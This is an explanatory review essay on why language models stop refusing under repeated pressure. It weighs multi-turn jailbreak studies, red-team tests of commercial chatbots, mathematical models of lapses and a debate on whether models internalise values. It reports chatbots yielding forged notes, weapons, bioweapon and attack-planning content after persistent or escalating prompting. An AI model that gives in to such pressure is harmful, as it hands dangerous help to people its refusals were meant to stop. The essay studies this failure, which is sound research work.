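# When language models stop refusing under repeated pressure: a shallow fault or unstable values?

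## How refusals are trained, and what "shallow" and "deep" mean here

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to decline some requests, such as those for weapon-making instructions or hate speech. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines because it judges the result harmful. A model that refuses a request at first will sometimes grant it later in the same conversation, once the user has argued, complained or simply asked again. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because something small and repairable goes wrong between recognising harm and declining to help, or because the model had no settled values behind the refusal.

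Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot to write a note in his mother's name excusing him from gym class. The chatbot declines because the note would deceive the school, and offers to help him talk to the teacher. He says it is only one lesson, and the chatbot apologizes and declines again. He then complains that a better assistant would have finished by now, and the chatbot writes the note. Nothing he said made the note less deceptive. If he had added a new fact, such as that his mother was dictating the note, changing its answer might have been good judgment. His case instead shows erosion, which is a fall over the course of a conversation in the chance that a model refuses the same underlying request. Erosion is one of several ways to reach a jailbreak, which is any input or conversation that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse.

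### Where refusals come from

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The first phase of training tunes these weights on an enormous body of text until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Nothing in this phase rewards refusal. The philosopher Millière points out in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that the resulting "base" model will continue the title of a dangerous manual much as it would continue any other title.

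Refusal comes from post-training, the later phase of training that teaches the model to follow instructions and to turn down harmful ones. Post-training usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample replies. In preference training, it sees two replies to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, an automatic scorer grades them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

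Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured what these stages do to Olmo 3, a family of models with a public training recipe. They put harmful requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench to the 7-billion-parameter versions. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, the version meant for everyday chat was down to 3.0%, and it finished post-training at 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the same sequence ran 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. Imitation did nearly all the work, in other words, and the later stages gave some of it back. (The base model did not refuse the other 61% of requests on SORRY-Bench. A rambling reply that helps nobody also counts as safe.)

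Safety examples are a small part of what the model is trained to imitate. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the full recipe for its chat version, in which 110,295 of 2,152,112 supervised prompts, about 5%, come from safety datasets. The preference stage uses 259,922 examples, including 10,000 synthetic conversations with more than one user turn. These are meant to make the model usable in realistic conversation, and the recipe does not describe them as practice in maintaining a refusal.

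Research datasets are even simpler. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one with about 5,000 harmful instructions, each paired with a safe refusal. The method in *TRACE* (2026) is meant to improve safety over whole conversations, but it trains on 400 single-turn examples, each with one request and one reply. The refusals have a median length of 14 words. The paper acknowledges that the link from this data to multi-turn conversations, where earlier messages stay in view, is an assumption rather than something the data contains.

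A model could learn many different rules from examples this short. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) had to add harmless one-sentence requests to its training mixture because nearly every short task request in the safety data was met with a refusal, and a model could have learned to refuse short tasks. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that refusal depended partly on whether a harmful request had a familiar grammatical form, and that training on more varied sentences substantially reduced this dependence. Single-turn training may similarly fail to teach a model to refuse in longer conversations. In *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, one small model with single-turn safety training scored 73.20 for safety on single requests and 26.94 in conversations.

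The largest developers now do more than this. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI used to train a boundary: each prompt was either safe, and the model should comply, or unsafe, and the model should refuse. For GPT-5 the company switched to grading the reply itself. Each sampled reply gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

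r = h × s

In this training, a harmful reply gets no reward, however useful it is, and a refusal that offers no alternative gets little. A model trained this way may answer a persistent user at length without refusing or doing harm, so a study that counts only refusals would overstate how much the model's safety behavior erodes under pressure.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, departs further from the short-example recipe. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the character the company wants Claude to have and says that Anthropic generally prefers cultivating values and judgment to imposing strict rules. According to Anthropic's announcement of the document, the company uses it at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write synthetic training data.

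### What changes during a conversation

Chatting with a model does not retrain it, so the same weights produced both the chatbot's first refusal and the forged note. The difference was in the input text.

The developer documentation for Claude makes the mechanics plain. By default, Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains, the service keeps no record between requests, so the developer's software sends the full conversation every time. Developers may even write the earlier assistant messages themselves, and the model will carry on from words it never produced. (A trial feature stores conversations for a few minutes, which saves resending them.)

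Write θ for the weights and c_t for everything in view at turn t. The chance of refusal at that turn is then

P_θ(refusal | c_t)

and erosion is a fall in this number as t grows, with the underlying request held constant. The subscript never changes. It is natural to say that the pupil wore the chatbot down, but nothing in the chatbot got tired, and whatever eroded was behaviour in a context. If he opens a new conversation and makes his original request, the context is back to c_1 and so is the original chance of refusal, unless the product copies notes from old chats into new ones. Note too that c_t includes the model's own replies. An apologetic second refusal becomes part of the text that the third reply has to continue.

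### Two diagnoses

We can ask whether a model's values are unstable without first settling whether models have minds, if we define "value" by behaviour. In this thin sense, a model values something if its outputs favour that thing across many topics and phrasings, including under pressure, so that an observer who knows the pattern can predict what the model will do in cases it wasn't trained on. Millière frames alignment in similarly behavioural terms. Askell and Carlsmith want more for Claude, "genuine care and ethical motivation", though they say they are uncertain whether it is conscious. Behavioural tests can only show whether a model has values in the thin sense.

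A model has internalised a value when the value guides it reliably across contexts. A model can describe a value, or usually follow it, without having internalised it. The pupil's chatbot, for example, could explain why forging notes is wrong.

Instability is shallow if the fault lies in the step from recognising harm to refusing, and deep if it lies in what the model values or in its lack of any settled values. The two diagnoses lead to different predictions on four points.

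| | Shallow instability | Deep instability |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model still recognise the harm as it complies? | Yes | Perhaps not, or it does and this makes no difference |
| Does a repair carry over to new kinds of pressure? | Largely | Hardly, beyond the cases trained on |
| Do other values, such as honesty, move too? | No | Yes |
| Does refusal return? | Yes, after a reminder or in a fresh context | In a fresh context; a reminder does little or soon wears off |

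These points are not equally telling, and some are lopsided.

Researchers try to detect recognition of harm from a model's internal activity. They look for a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, patterns in that activity that track the model's recognition of harm and its tendency to refuse, or they train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect such a property. Recent work has found that recognition and refusal can be told apart, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reviews and extends that work. Its results for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, fit a picture in which early layers register harm and layers from the sixteenth onward carry out the refusal. Shallow instability is therefore at least a coherent possibility, since a model could recognize harm without that signal leading to a refusal. If recognition disappears, shallow instability is the wrong diagnosis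 for that conversation, because there is no signal for later layers to act on. Persistent recognition would not rule out deep instability, though, because a model can recognize harm and still have no stable tendency to avoid it.

Whether a successful repair shows that a fault was shallow depends on what the repair taught. Anthropic reported in 2026 that training Claude on a small set of chats in which it advised users facing ethical dilemmas cut its misconduct to zero in a quite different test, where the model acted on its own with software tools. That impressive carry-over does not show that the original fault was shallow, because the training may have instilled values that were missing. A cleaner test applies a targeted patch, meaning training aimed at one known class of failures, and checks whether refusals then hold against another class of pressure.

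To illustrate the prediction about other values, suppose the pupil gets the forged note and then asks whether his essay is any good. If the chatbot also starts praising a bad essay, the problem extends beyond refusal.

Clearing the context is almost useless for telling a shallow fault from unstable values, because the weights are fixed and refusal returns in a fresh conversation either way. A reminder is a better test because the earlier pressure is still in the context when the model reads it. But a model with no settled values might go along with whoever pushed last, including whoever gave the reminder, so a refusal that returns is only weak evidence of an underlying value. The evidence is stronger if the refusal then holds when the user presses again.

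### The trouble with "shallow alignment"

The phrase "shallow alignment", common in this literature, describes safety training that changed only surface behaviour. People use it in arguments for both sides, so its use is often not support for the shallow diagnosis.

The term "shallow" comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, who used it for safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They thought better training could fix this flaw, and more recent work often shares their optimism. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the flaw to generated text staying consistent with what precedes it, and calls for training that links recognizing harm to recovering from it at any point in a reply.

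Millière cites the same 2024 paper but draws nearly the opposite lesson. Millière argues that preference training patches behaviour for narrow families of prompts but never teaches models to weigh one norm against another, so more of the same training would not help and companies are left in an endless game of "whack-a-mole".

The two camps largely agree about how deep refusal training goes but disagree about the model underneath. If the training is shallow, the underlying model might still reliably detect harm and need only a better connection between that detection and its replies. It might equally be a text predictor with no leaning either way. Measuring the depth of the training cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

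"Shallow" can also mean that refusal depends on a small part of the network. Nguyen and colleagues list studies that trace it to 50 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in Llama models, to 5% of neurons, or even to a single neuron. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that finding a localised component shows that some refusal behaviour is modular, not that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. The concentration also varies with the training method. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on examples that included reasoning about why a request was harmful, the refusal signal in two of them built up gradually across the layers instead of peaking in the middle.

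An experiment in *ShallowDefend* (2026) shows that the label "shallow" can fit awkwardly. The paper uses shallow alignment as a defence in multi-turn conversations, training models to decide explicitly whether to refuse or comply before they reply. When the experiment forced models without safety training to choose refusal, they became perfectly safe, as one would expect if refusing were a matter of getting the opening right. But when it forced safety-trained models to choose compliance, their replies stayed far safer than those of models without safety training that were also forced to comply, so the training had changed more than the decision.

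## How far refusals weaken, and how much of it is just repeated attempts

Measuring erosion requires long conversations in which the user keeps pursuing one request. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, generated thousands of these by having a language model play the user. The simulated user relied on persistence and used none of the usual jailbreak techniques.

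The study tested three models whose weights anyone can download: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each conversation opened with one of two harmful requests, either for specialised medical advice that should come from a professional or for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the model being tested, instructed to keep pursuing the original goal, wrote every later user message. The safety classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The safe-response rate at a given point in the conversation is the share of replies there labelled safe.

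Salmani and Lewis count messages from zero, so the opening request is at depth 0, the model's first reply at depth 1 and the user's next message at depth 2. Depth 11 is therefore the model's sixth reply, and depth 101 is its 51st.

In the short conversations, the model wrote two alternative replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two alternative answers to each of those, and the branching continued to depth 11. Each tree contains 2^11 = 2,048 complete conversations, and the researchers built ten trees for each pairing of model and request. A full tree of depth 101 would have more than 10^30 branches, so they ran the long conversations as single paths, 2,500 for each pairing.

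| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply (depth 11) | 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The safe-response rate fell by 39 to 57 percentage points between the first and sixth replies in every pairing. It fell by only another 16 to 23 points over the next 45 replies.

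Salmani and Lewis offer this as proof that the decline can happen. With only two requests and three fairly small models, the study is too small to show how common it is. A single classifier, Llama Guard, decided what counted as safe, and another judge might treat half-refusals or general medical information differently. Llama Guard may also have judged replies more strictly as the surrounding conversation became more harmful. Each model's simulated user was a copy of that model, so the users differed in ability. Gemma's low scores on the medical request might therefore reflect weak refusals or a persuasive simulated user.

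### What repeated attempts would do on their own

All of these numbers could be accurate even if the models became no easier to persuade. If a model grants a certain request 5% of the time, a user who makes the request once in each of twenty fresh conversations has a 1 − 0.95^20 = 64% chance of succeeding at least once, though the model is just as likely to refuse the twentieth time as the first.

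Yang and colleagues (2025) argued for this reading in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem*, finding that multi-turn attacks worked about as well as starting over and retrying single-turn ones. *MT-JailBench* (2026) adds that one multi-turn method may beat another simply because it has a larger search budget. In contrast, *MultiBreak* (2026) found that multi-turn conversations beat single prompts even with one attempt each, by a margin that grew with the number of turns. However, a longer conversation still gives the model more chances to comply within that one attempt.

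These studies report attack success rates, the share of attempts or conversations in which the model complies. A single lapse makes a whole conversation count as a success for the attacker. The safe-response rate is instead measured separately at each reply. If every reply independently had a 90% chance of being safe, the rate would be 90% at both the sixth reply and the 51st. Repeated attempts can't produce the falling rates in the table unless something carries over from one reply to the next.

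The sceptic's best addition is that lapses last. Since each reply continues from the earlier ones, a model that has complied once may go on complying. Strictly speaking this is still erosion, but of a limited kind. A model that has refused so far is no more likely to give in at the sixth reply than it was at the first. Call that chance the lapse rate, *p*. If it never changes and no lapse is ever undone, the share of safe replies at reply *n* is the share of conversations that have not lapsed yet:

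S_n = (1 − p)^n

For GPT-OSS-20B on the medical request, *p* is 10%, so the formula predicts a refusal rate of 0.9^6 = 53% at the sixth reply. Salmani and Lewis observed 46%. For Gemma, the formula predicts 0.85^6 = 38%, which matches the observed rate. The other four pairings began at 100%, so the formula predicts no decline, but they fell to between 43% and 61%. Taken at face value, the lapse rate rose in five of the six pairings.

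That count is less reliable than it seems because it rests on small samples. In the short experiment, each tree begins with two replies, so ten trees yield 20 first replies per pairing, and "90%" means 18 out of 20. A true rate between about 68% and 99% could plausibly produce that result, and the prediction for the sixth reply would then range from 10% to 93%. Gemma's exact match and the seven-point gap for GPT-OSS-20B are therefore both weak evidence.

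Even a perfect score on 20 first replies doesn't rule out a substantial lapse rate, because a model that lapses 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of achieving one. If it kept lapsing at that rate, about 41% of its sixth replies would be safe. All four pairings that started at 100% stayed above that figure, so no single pairing in the short experiment rules out a constant lapse rate.

Together, the four pairings come close to ruling out a constant lapse rate. All 80 of their first replies were safe. If the pairings share one lapse rate, which is a rough assumption, it is unlikely to be above 4%. Even at 4%, about 80% of sixth replies should have been safe, but the average was 53%. Salmani and Lewis give the same first-reply rates for their long experiment, which had 2,500 conversations per pairing. If the 100% figures hold there, the lapse rate at the first reply was below 1%, and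 the fall by the sixth is far too large for a constant rate to explain.

So in these four pairings, the models probably became more likely to lapse after the first reply. This doesn't show that the earlier conversation weakened them, because the user's later messages may be more forceful than the first. The opening message is a bare request, while the later ones are written by a model told to persist. The fourth message might have worked just as well at the start of a fresh conversation.

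Salmani and Lewis checked whether the simulated user's messages grew more harmful by running them through the same classifier. The messages generally became safer over the long conversations. From about depth 30 or 40, roughly half or more were rated safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the share of the assistant's replies rated safe kept falling. The researchers conclude that increasingly harmful user messages can't be the whole explanation and that the accumulated history probably plays a part. They also note that a message can look safe and still pursue the harmful goal. For instance, once the pupil has his forged note, "make it sound more like her" is innocent by itself. The user's messages may have become milder because the model was already helping.

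*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how much the conversation history matters in jailbreaks that adapt to the model's replies. On average, replaying about half of the attacker's messages in a new conversation recovered the same progress, though the attacker may have needed the omitted messages to discover the ones that were replayed.

### Why the rate levels off

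In the long conversations, the sceptic's formula has the opposite problem and predicts too much failure. If GPT-OSS-20B lapsed at a constant rate of 10% per reply and never recovered, only 0.9^51 = 0.5% of its 51st replies to the medical request would be safe, or about 12 conversations out of 2,500. The observed share was 28%, or 700 conversations.

Some models may return to safe replies after lapsing. To see how much recovery the numbers require, let *a* be the chance that an unsafe reply follows a safe one, and *b* the chance that a safe reply follows an unsafe one. Then

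S_{n+1} = (1 − a)S_n + b(1 − S_n)

and the safe-response rate settles at b/(a + b) instead of falling to zero. The next table keeps *a* at its first-reply level and chooses *b* to match the 51st reply, so only the sixth-reply column tests the model.

| Medical request | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, observed | 46% | 28% |
| Constant 10% lapse rate, no recovery | 53% | 0.5% |
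| Constant 10% lapse rate, 3.9% recovery | 57% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-26B, observed | 38% | 15% |
| Constant 15% lapse rate, no recovery | 38% | 0.03% |
| Constant 15% lapse rate, 2.6% recovery | 41% | 15% |

Even a small chance of recovering makes a large difference to the refusal rate. Assuming fixed chances of lapsing and recovering predicts Gemma's later figures to within three points. The error for GPT-OSS-20B is eleven points, which is not surprising when the starting rate comes from 20 replies. So these two models may not have become easier to persuade on the medical request as the conversation went on. The same approach fails for the pairings that began at 100% refusal, because it gives them a lapse rate of zero and so predicts that they never stop refusing.

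The average could also level off without any model recovering, because conversations may differ in how dangerous they are. The simulated user might quickly find an effective argument in some and repeat a useless one fifty times in others. The vulnerable conversations would then fail early, leaving the resistant ones. Some late replies might also count as safe because the conversation had drifted to a harmless topic, which could happen when two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model exchange a hundred messages.

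If models often return to refusing with all the pressure and their own concessions still in the context, they have kept the capacity to refuse, which fits shallow instability somewhat better than deep. If the flat part of the curve instead consists of conversations that never lapsed, we learn more from it about the simulated user than about the model. Distinguishing these cases requires the sequence of safe and unsafe replies in each conversation, not just average rates.

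### Gradual slides and sudden switches

Averages can also hide how a lapse begins. Suppose a hundred pupils each ask a chatbot for a forged note six times, and 55 of the chatbots refuse the sixth request. The other 45 may each have switched, at different moments, from always refusing to always complying. Or all hundred may have shifted gradually from certain refusal to a 55% chance of it. The average refusal rate would follow the same smooth curve in both cases, but a seventh request would distinguish them. Almost exactly the same 55 chatbots will refuse again if each one switches abruptly, while a new and mostly random selection will refuse if they all shift gradually.

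Two physicists at George Washington University have proposed a mathematical account of sudden switches. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, start from the fact that a model represents text internally as vectors, or lists of numbers. The dot product of two vectors is larger when they point in similar directions. Let B be the average vector for some desirable statements, such as "The Earth is round", and D the average for undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". Let C be the average vector for the conversation so far. The central quantity is

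x = C · (D − B)

If *x* is positive, the conversation lies closer to the undesirable statements, and the formula predicts undesirable text straight away. If *x* is negative, desirable text comes first. What happens next depends on B · (D − B). When this is negative, desirable text reinforces itself and no switch occurs. When it is positive, each new piece of desirable text actually moves the conversation towards a switch, which arrives after roughly

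n* = [C · (D − B)] / [B · (B − D)] × exp(B · (C − B))

pieces of desirable text.

An earlier paper, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), gives the example vectors C = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). Here *x* is −0.11, so the output starts out desirable. But B · (D − B) is 0.08, which is positive, so the output will later become undesirable. The formula gives n* = (−0.11 / −0.08) × e^(−0.32), or almost exactly 1, so the model produces one piece of desirable text before it switches.

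In this toy model, the conversation vector C drifts gradually until *x* crosses zero. The output then changes abruptly because, with little randomness in the sampling, the larger dot product determines the output. Undesirable text moves the conversation further towards D, so the lapse sustains itself. This is one way to produce the lasting lapses that the sceptic's reading requires. The lapse rate could also rise during a conversation, since each message moves C.

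It is unclear whether refusals in real chatbots behave like this. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reported in October that a simple formula predicts when AI chatbots will get out of control, and that the researchers were publishing it in the journal *Patterns*. But the direct tests of the formula used GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, older models that predict text and were never trained to refuse. The researchers gave seven of these models three loaded questions each, such as whether vaccines are dangerous. In 19 of the 21 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether undesirable text would appear immediately or after a delay.

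That is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the switches were immediate. In the February paper, which covers six of the seven models, the formula got 16 of 18 cases right, while always guessing "immediate" would have got 13 right. A method with a 13-in-18 chance of being right on each case would get 16 or more right about one time in eleven.

A different test used real chat logs from people who reported psychological harm. In April 2025, eleven months before Stanford researchers released the logs, the two physicists posted predictions about how undesirable content spreads through a chat. The analysis covered 207,443 assistant replies in 3,278 conversations. The odds of an undesirable reply were 4.7 times as high for each step up in the share of earlier content that was undesirable, and 2.7 times as high if the user's last message was undesirable. Conversation length made no detectable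 difference.

These results count against the idea that models get worse simply because a conversation gets longer. They also suggest that depth matters in the Salmani and Lewis curves because harmful content accumulates with it. But the logs come from only 19 people, and a correlation can't show that earlier replies caused later ones. A user who keeps returning to a delusion will get many bad replies even from a model with no memory of the conversation. Within a conversation, the correlation between one reply being undesirable and the next was only 0.09, which is far above what shuffled conversations produce but lower than a permanent switch to undesirable replies would produce.

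Johnson and Huo accept that safety training can in principle move B and D far enough apart that the model never switches on a given subject. But they argue that B and D still compete, so a new subject or an unfamiliar prompt could bring the switch back. If so, targeted patches would work where developers apply them and fail elsewhere, as deep instability predicts. The experiments don't test this, since none compares a model before and after such training.

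### Commercial models

Cisco has the broadest set of comparisons for commercial models. Its paper *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The tests did not include the extra filters that a finished product may add.

The last column below is a calculation from their figures. If single-turn attacks succeed with probability *s* and multi-turn attacks with probability *m*, then

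k = ln(1 − m) / ln(1 − s)

is the number of independent single-turn tries that would give the multi-turn success rate.

| Model | Single-turn attack success | Multi-turn attack success | Equivalent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 2.1 |
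| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 5.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 0.2 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | 0.3 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | 0.4 |

Some models fail much more often in multi-turn tests than in single-turn ones, and GPT-5.4 fails nine times as often. For most of the models that got worse, five to seven fresh single-turn attempts would have produced as high a failure rate, and a persistent attacker can easily make that many. Conley and Chang did not give the single-turn attacker an equal number of attempts, so their figures can't separate refusals weakening during a conversation from the effect of repeated attempts. GPT-5.4 is the best candidate for an effect beyond repeated attempts, because it would take about ten to match its multi-turn failure rate.

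The true equivalents are probably higher than those in the table. The formula assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed, but a model may grant some requests every time and others never. Retrying requests it never grants would not help, so reaching the same success rate would take more tries.

Multi-turn attacks succeeded much less often than single-turn attacks against the three Amazon Nova models. Neither erosion of refusals nor extra attempts could lower the success rate, so the two sets of attacks probably differ in difficulty. Many of the single-turn prompts are elaborate manipulations, and Cisco chose its prompts partly for their high success rates. This also makes comparisons for the other models less reliable, since a rise from 2.74% to 24.68% may partly reflect the change of prompts.

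The two Grok rows use the same attacks and differ only in whether reasoning is switched on, which lets the model work through the problem before replying. With reasoning on, the multi-turn failure rate halves, while the single-turn rate falls by less than a third. Cisco's blog post on the study also cites the company's earlier tests of eight open-weight models, in which multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones. Because the gap varies this much, it looks more like a product of training and settings than a fixed effect of long conversations.

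*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Cisco's researchers had since obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The article's headline adds that success rates "hit 88%", but that number appears to be the May report's figure for Grok with reasoning off, which covers all the subjects tested, not just biology.

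In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as finished products, including their filters. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, the testers triggered safeguards on all four platforms and got past them with common techniques. Each platform produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) adds that every chatbot refused at first. The companies objected that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have supplied the same material, and said they had strengthened their safeguards since May.

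The GAO results matter for public safety whatever the explanation, but they provide almost no evidence about whether refusals erode under repeated pressure. Twelve hours allows a great many attempts, and the published summary gives the number of successful plans but not the number of refusals. A model with perfectly steady values and a small error rate might also fail such a test.

Johnson and Huo describe a study in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put ten chatbots through conversations that escalated in four stages towards planning violence. Across 720 replies, the share that gave harmful help ranged from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity. Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its replies, though some of these also contained partial help. The spread again suggests that developers have considerable influence over how well refusals hold up. However, the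 researchers didn't test the same final request in a fresh conversation, so the study doesn't show how much the escalation contributed.

OpenAI acknowledged in an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly direct a person who mentions suicide to a hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The post contains no measurements. Repeated attempts explain this kind of failure less easily than they explain a jailbreak, because a person in distress is not resubmitting a forbidden request until one version gets through.

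## The view that the model never internalised the values

Some researchers read failures like these as evidence about a model's values as well as its safeguards. If a complaint is enough to get a forged note out of a chatbot, they argue, then avoiding harm was never something the chatbot valued. Gavin Leech, an AI researcher, gave the barest statement of this argument in 2025. He was answering a claim that developers had basically solved the "value loading" problem, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom posed in 2014: how to get a value into an artificial agent so that the agent pursues it as a final goal. Leech's argument runs:

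1. Hostile text, with no change to the weights, can put any large language model into an unaligned mode.
2. If text alone can do this to a system, the system has not internalised its values.
3. So language models have not internalised their values.
4. Value loading is the problem of making a system internalise values.
5. So nobody has solved value loading for language models.

The argument is valid, and its fourth line is close to a definition. The remaining questions are whether jailbreaks work on every model and whether Leech is right about what they show.

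Jailbreaks still seem to work on every model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on tests at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported success against every leading system. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, covers a November 2026 contest in which participants got a harmful result from 0.3% of their messages to the most resistant model and 11.4% of those to the least resistant. If each message were an independent try, an attacker would need about 230 messages for an even chance of at least one harmful result from the most resistant model, and about six for the least resistant.

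### Must a value survive every input?

The step from jailbreaks to values is harder to defend. Read literally, it says that a model has internalised the avoidance of harm only if

P_θ(refusal | c) ≥ 1 − ε for every context c that contains a harmful request

where ε is some tiny tolerated failure rate. A single bad context, among all the text anyone could possibly type, is enough to fail.

Probably no language model could pass this test. A model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers. According to the discussion of *eliciting bad contexts*, a post on the Alignment Forum, someone who can set those numbers freely at just one position can dictate about 124 tokens of output, with a 50% success rate. Chat users can only choose tokens, but searching over tokens gives them a weaker form of the same control. If every model fails the test, however its developers trained it, the test can't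 tell us which models have values.

A commenter on another forum post about jailbreaks points out that humans have adversarial inputs too, and that even a sound cryptographic system has an input that opens it, namely the right password. The commenter argues that what matters is how much effort it takes to find one.

Leech seems to accept something like this elsewhere in the same piece. He describes internalising a value as preferring it "very reliably", which is a matter of degree. He also says it may be unfair to expect a model's values to survive someone retraining its weights, because human values mostly wouldn't survive the equivalent either. The same leniency should arguably apply when inputs, rather than retraining, make a model's values give way.

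So the argument needs a weaker second premise, such as that if ordinary, easily produced text can put a system into an unaligned mode, the system has not internalised its values. This version is much more plausible, and it makes erosion better evidence for Leech than most jailbreaks are. A string of gibberish that takes a computer hours to find is weak evidence of what a model values, but repeating a request is easy, and annoyed users do it without intending any attack.

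Even the repaired argument doesn't settle whether the instability is shallow or deep. A model would be unreliable if the connection between recognising harm and refusing were faulty, or if it had no settled values at all. "Not internalised" describes this unreliability without identifying which of the two caused it.

### Pressman's reply

Leech was responding to JD Pressman, who writes about language models. Pressman had said that the value loading problem "has basically been solved" and complained that people would rather "hem and haw about jailbreaks" than acknowledge it. After Leech sent him the argument, Pressman said that "internalize" should probably have been "generalize" and that "solved" was probably an overstatement. He blamed the overstatement on his extreme frustration with people who make the opposite mistake and pretend there has been hardly any progress.

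The remaining claim is that a language model could plausibly serve as a descriptive model of ordinary human value judgments, which developers can use to steer behaviour. Pressman says that before language models, nobody could imagine even in principle how to get those judgments into a machine. Pressman can describe the values of people he disagrees with, and someone who repeatedly wiped his memory and prompted him for those descriptions would find them useful even though he doesn't share the values.

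He also doubts that the language model is the right place to look for internalised values, because he sees it as resembling a person's subconscious. He supposes that if the layers on top of his own subconscious were stripped away, the right prompts would get it to say all kinds of nasty things, but it wouldn't be the complete agent. A complete artificial agent might add a planner, which predicts what kinds of things will be happening, and a mechanism that intervenes when an output is unacceptable. Together they would detect when a conversation was going wrong.

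Pressman concedes that this is partly guesswork. Circuit Breakers, an existing mechanism of the second kind, "was not invincible". He isn't sure anyone can secure a text predictor that has no agenda of its own with which to resist pressure, and a more resistant design may have to leave some of the conversation's tokens unprocessed. He also doesn't think that good descriptions of values make AI safe by default, and says that naively training a system to score well against such a description would definitely give bad results.

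He predicted that jailbreaks would follow the same course as "hallucinations", the confident falsehoods that models produce. People would keep complaining as the problem shrank, and eventually notice that it had become rare in real products. He thought developers had hardly tried most of the possible remedies because stopping jailbreaks wasn't a major priority for them.

A year later the forecast looks half right, because jailbreaks have become expensive where developers have invested in preventing them but remain cheap elsewhere. Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a search for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable and work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI tested four leading models with several hundred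 thousand prompts built by recombining known techniques. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would have to spend over $14,000 to find one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, less than $300 was enough.

The contest figures also suggest that success increasingly takes skill. Gray Swan counts 4,508 participants and 5.7 million messages, or over 1,200 messages each on average, yet only 1,179 people managed a single break. Those who did averaged 133. (Many of the others may simply have given up early.)

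But Pressman and Leech can both be right, Pressman about jailbreaks and Leech about values. The safeguards that FAR.AI tested include input and output filters and monitors that read a model's reasoning, as well as refusal training. Suppose the pupil's school installs a filter that deletes forged notes. He will never get one again, even if the chatbot writes it every time. That would satisfy Pressman, who cares about the complete agent, but it would not show whether the model's own refusals hold.

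### A simple rule and its substitutes

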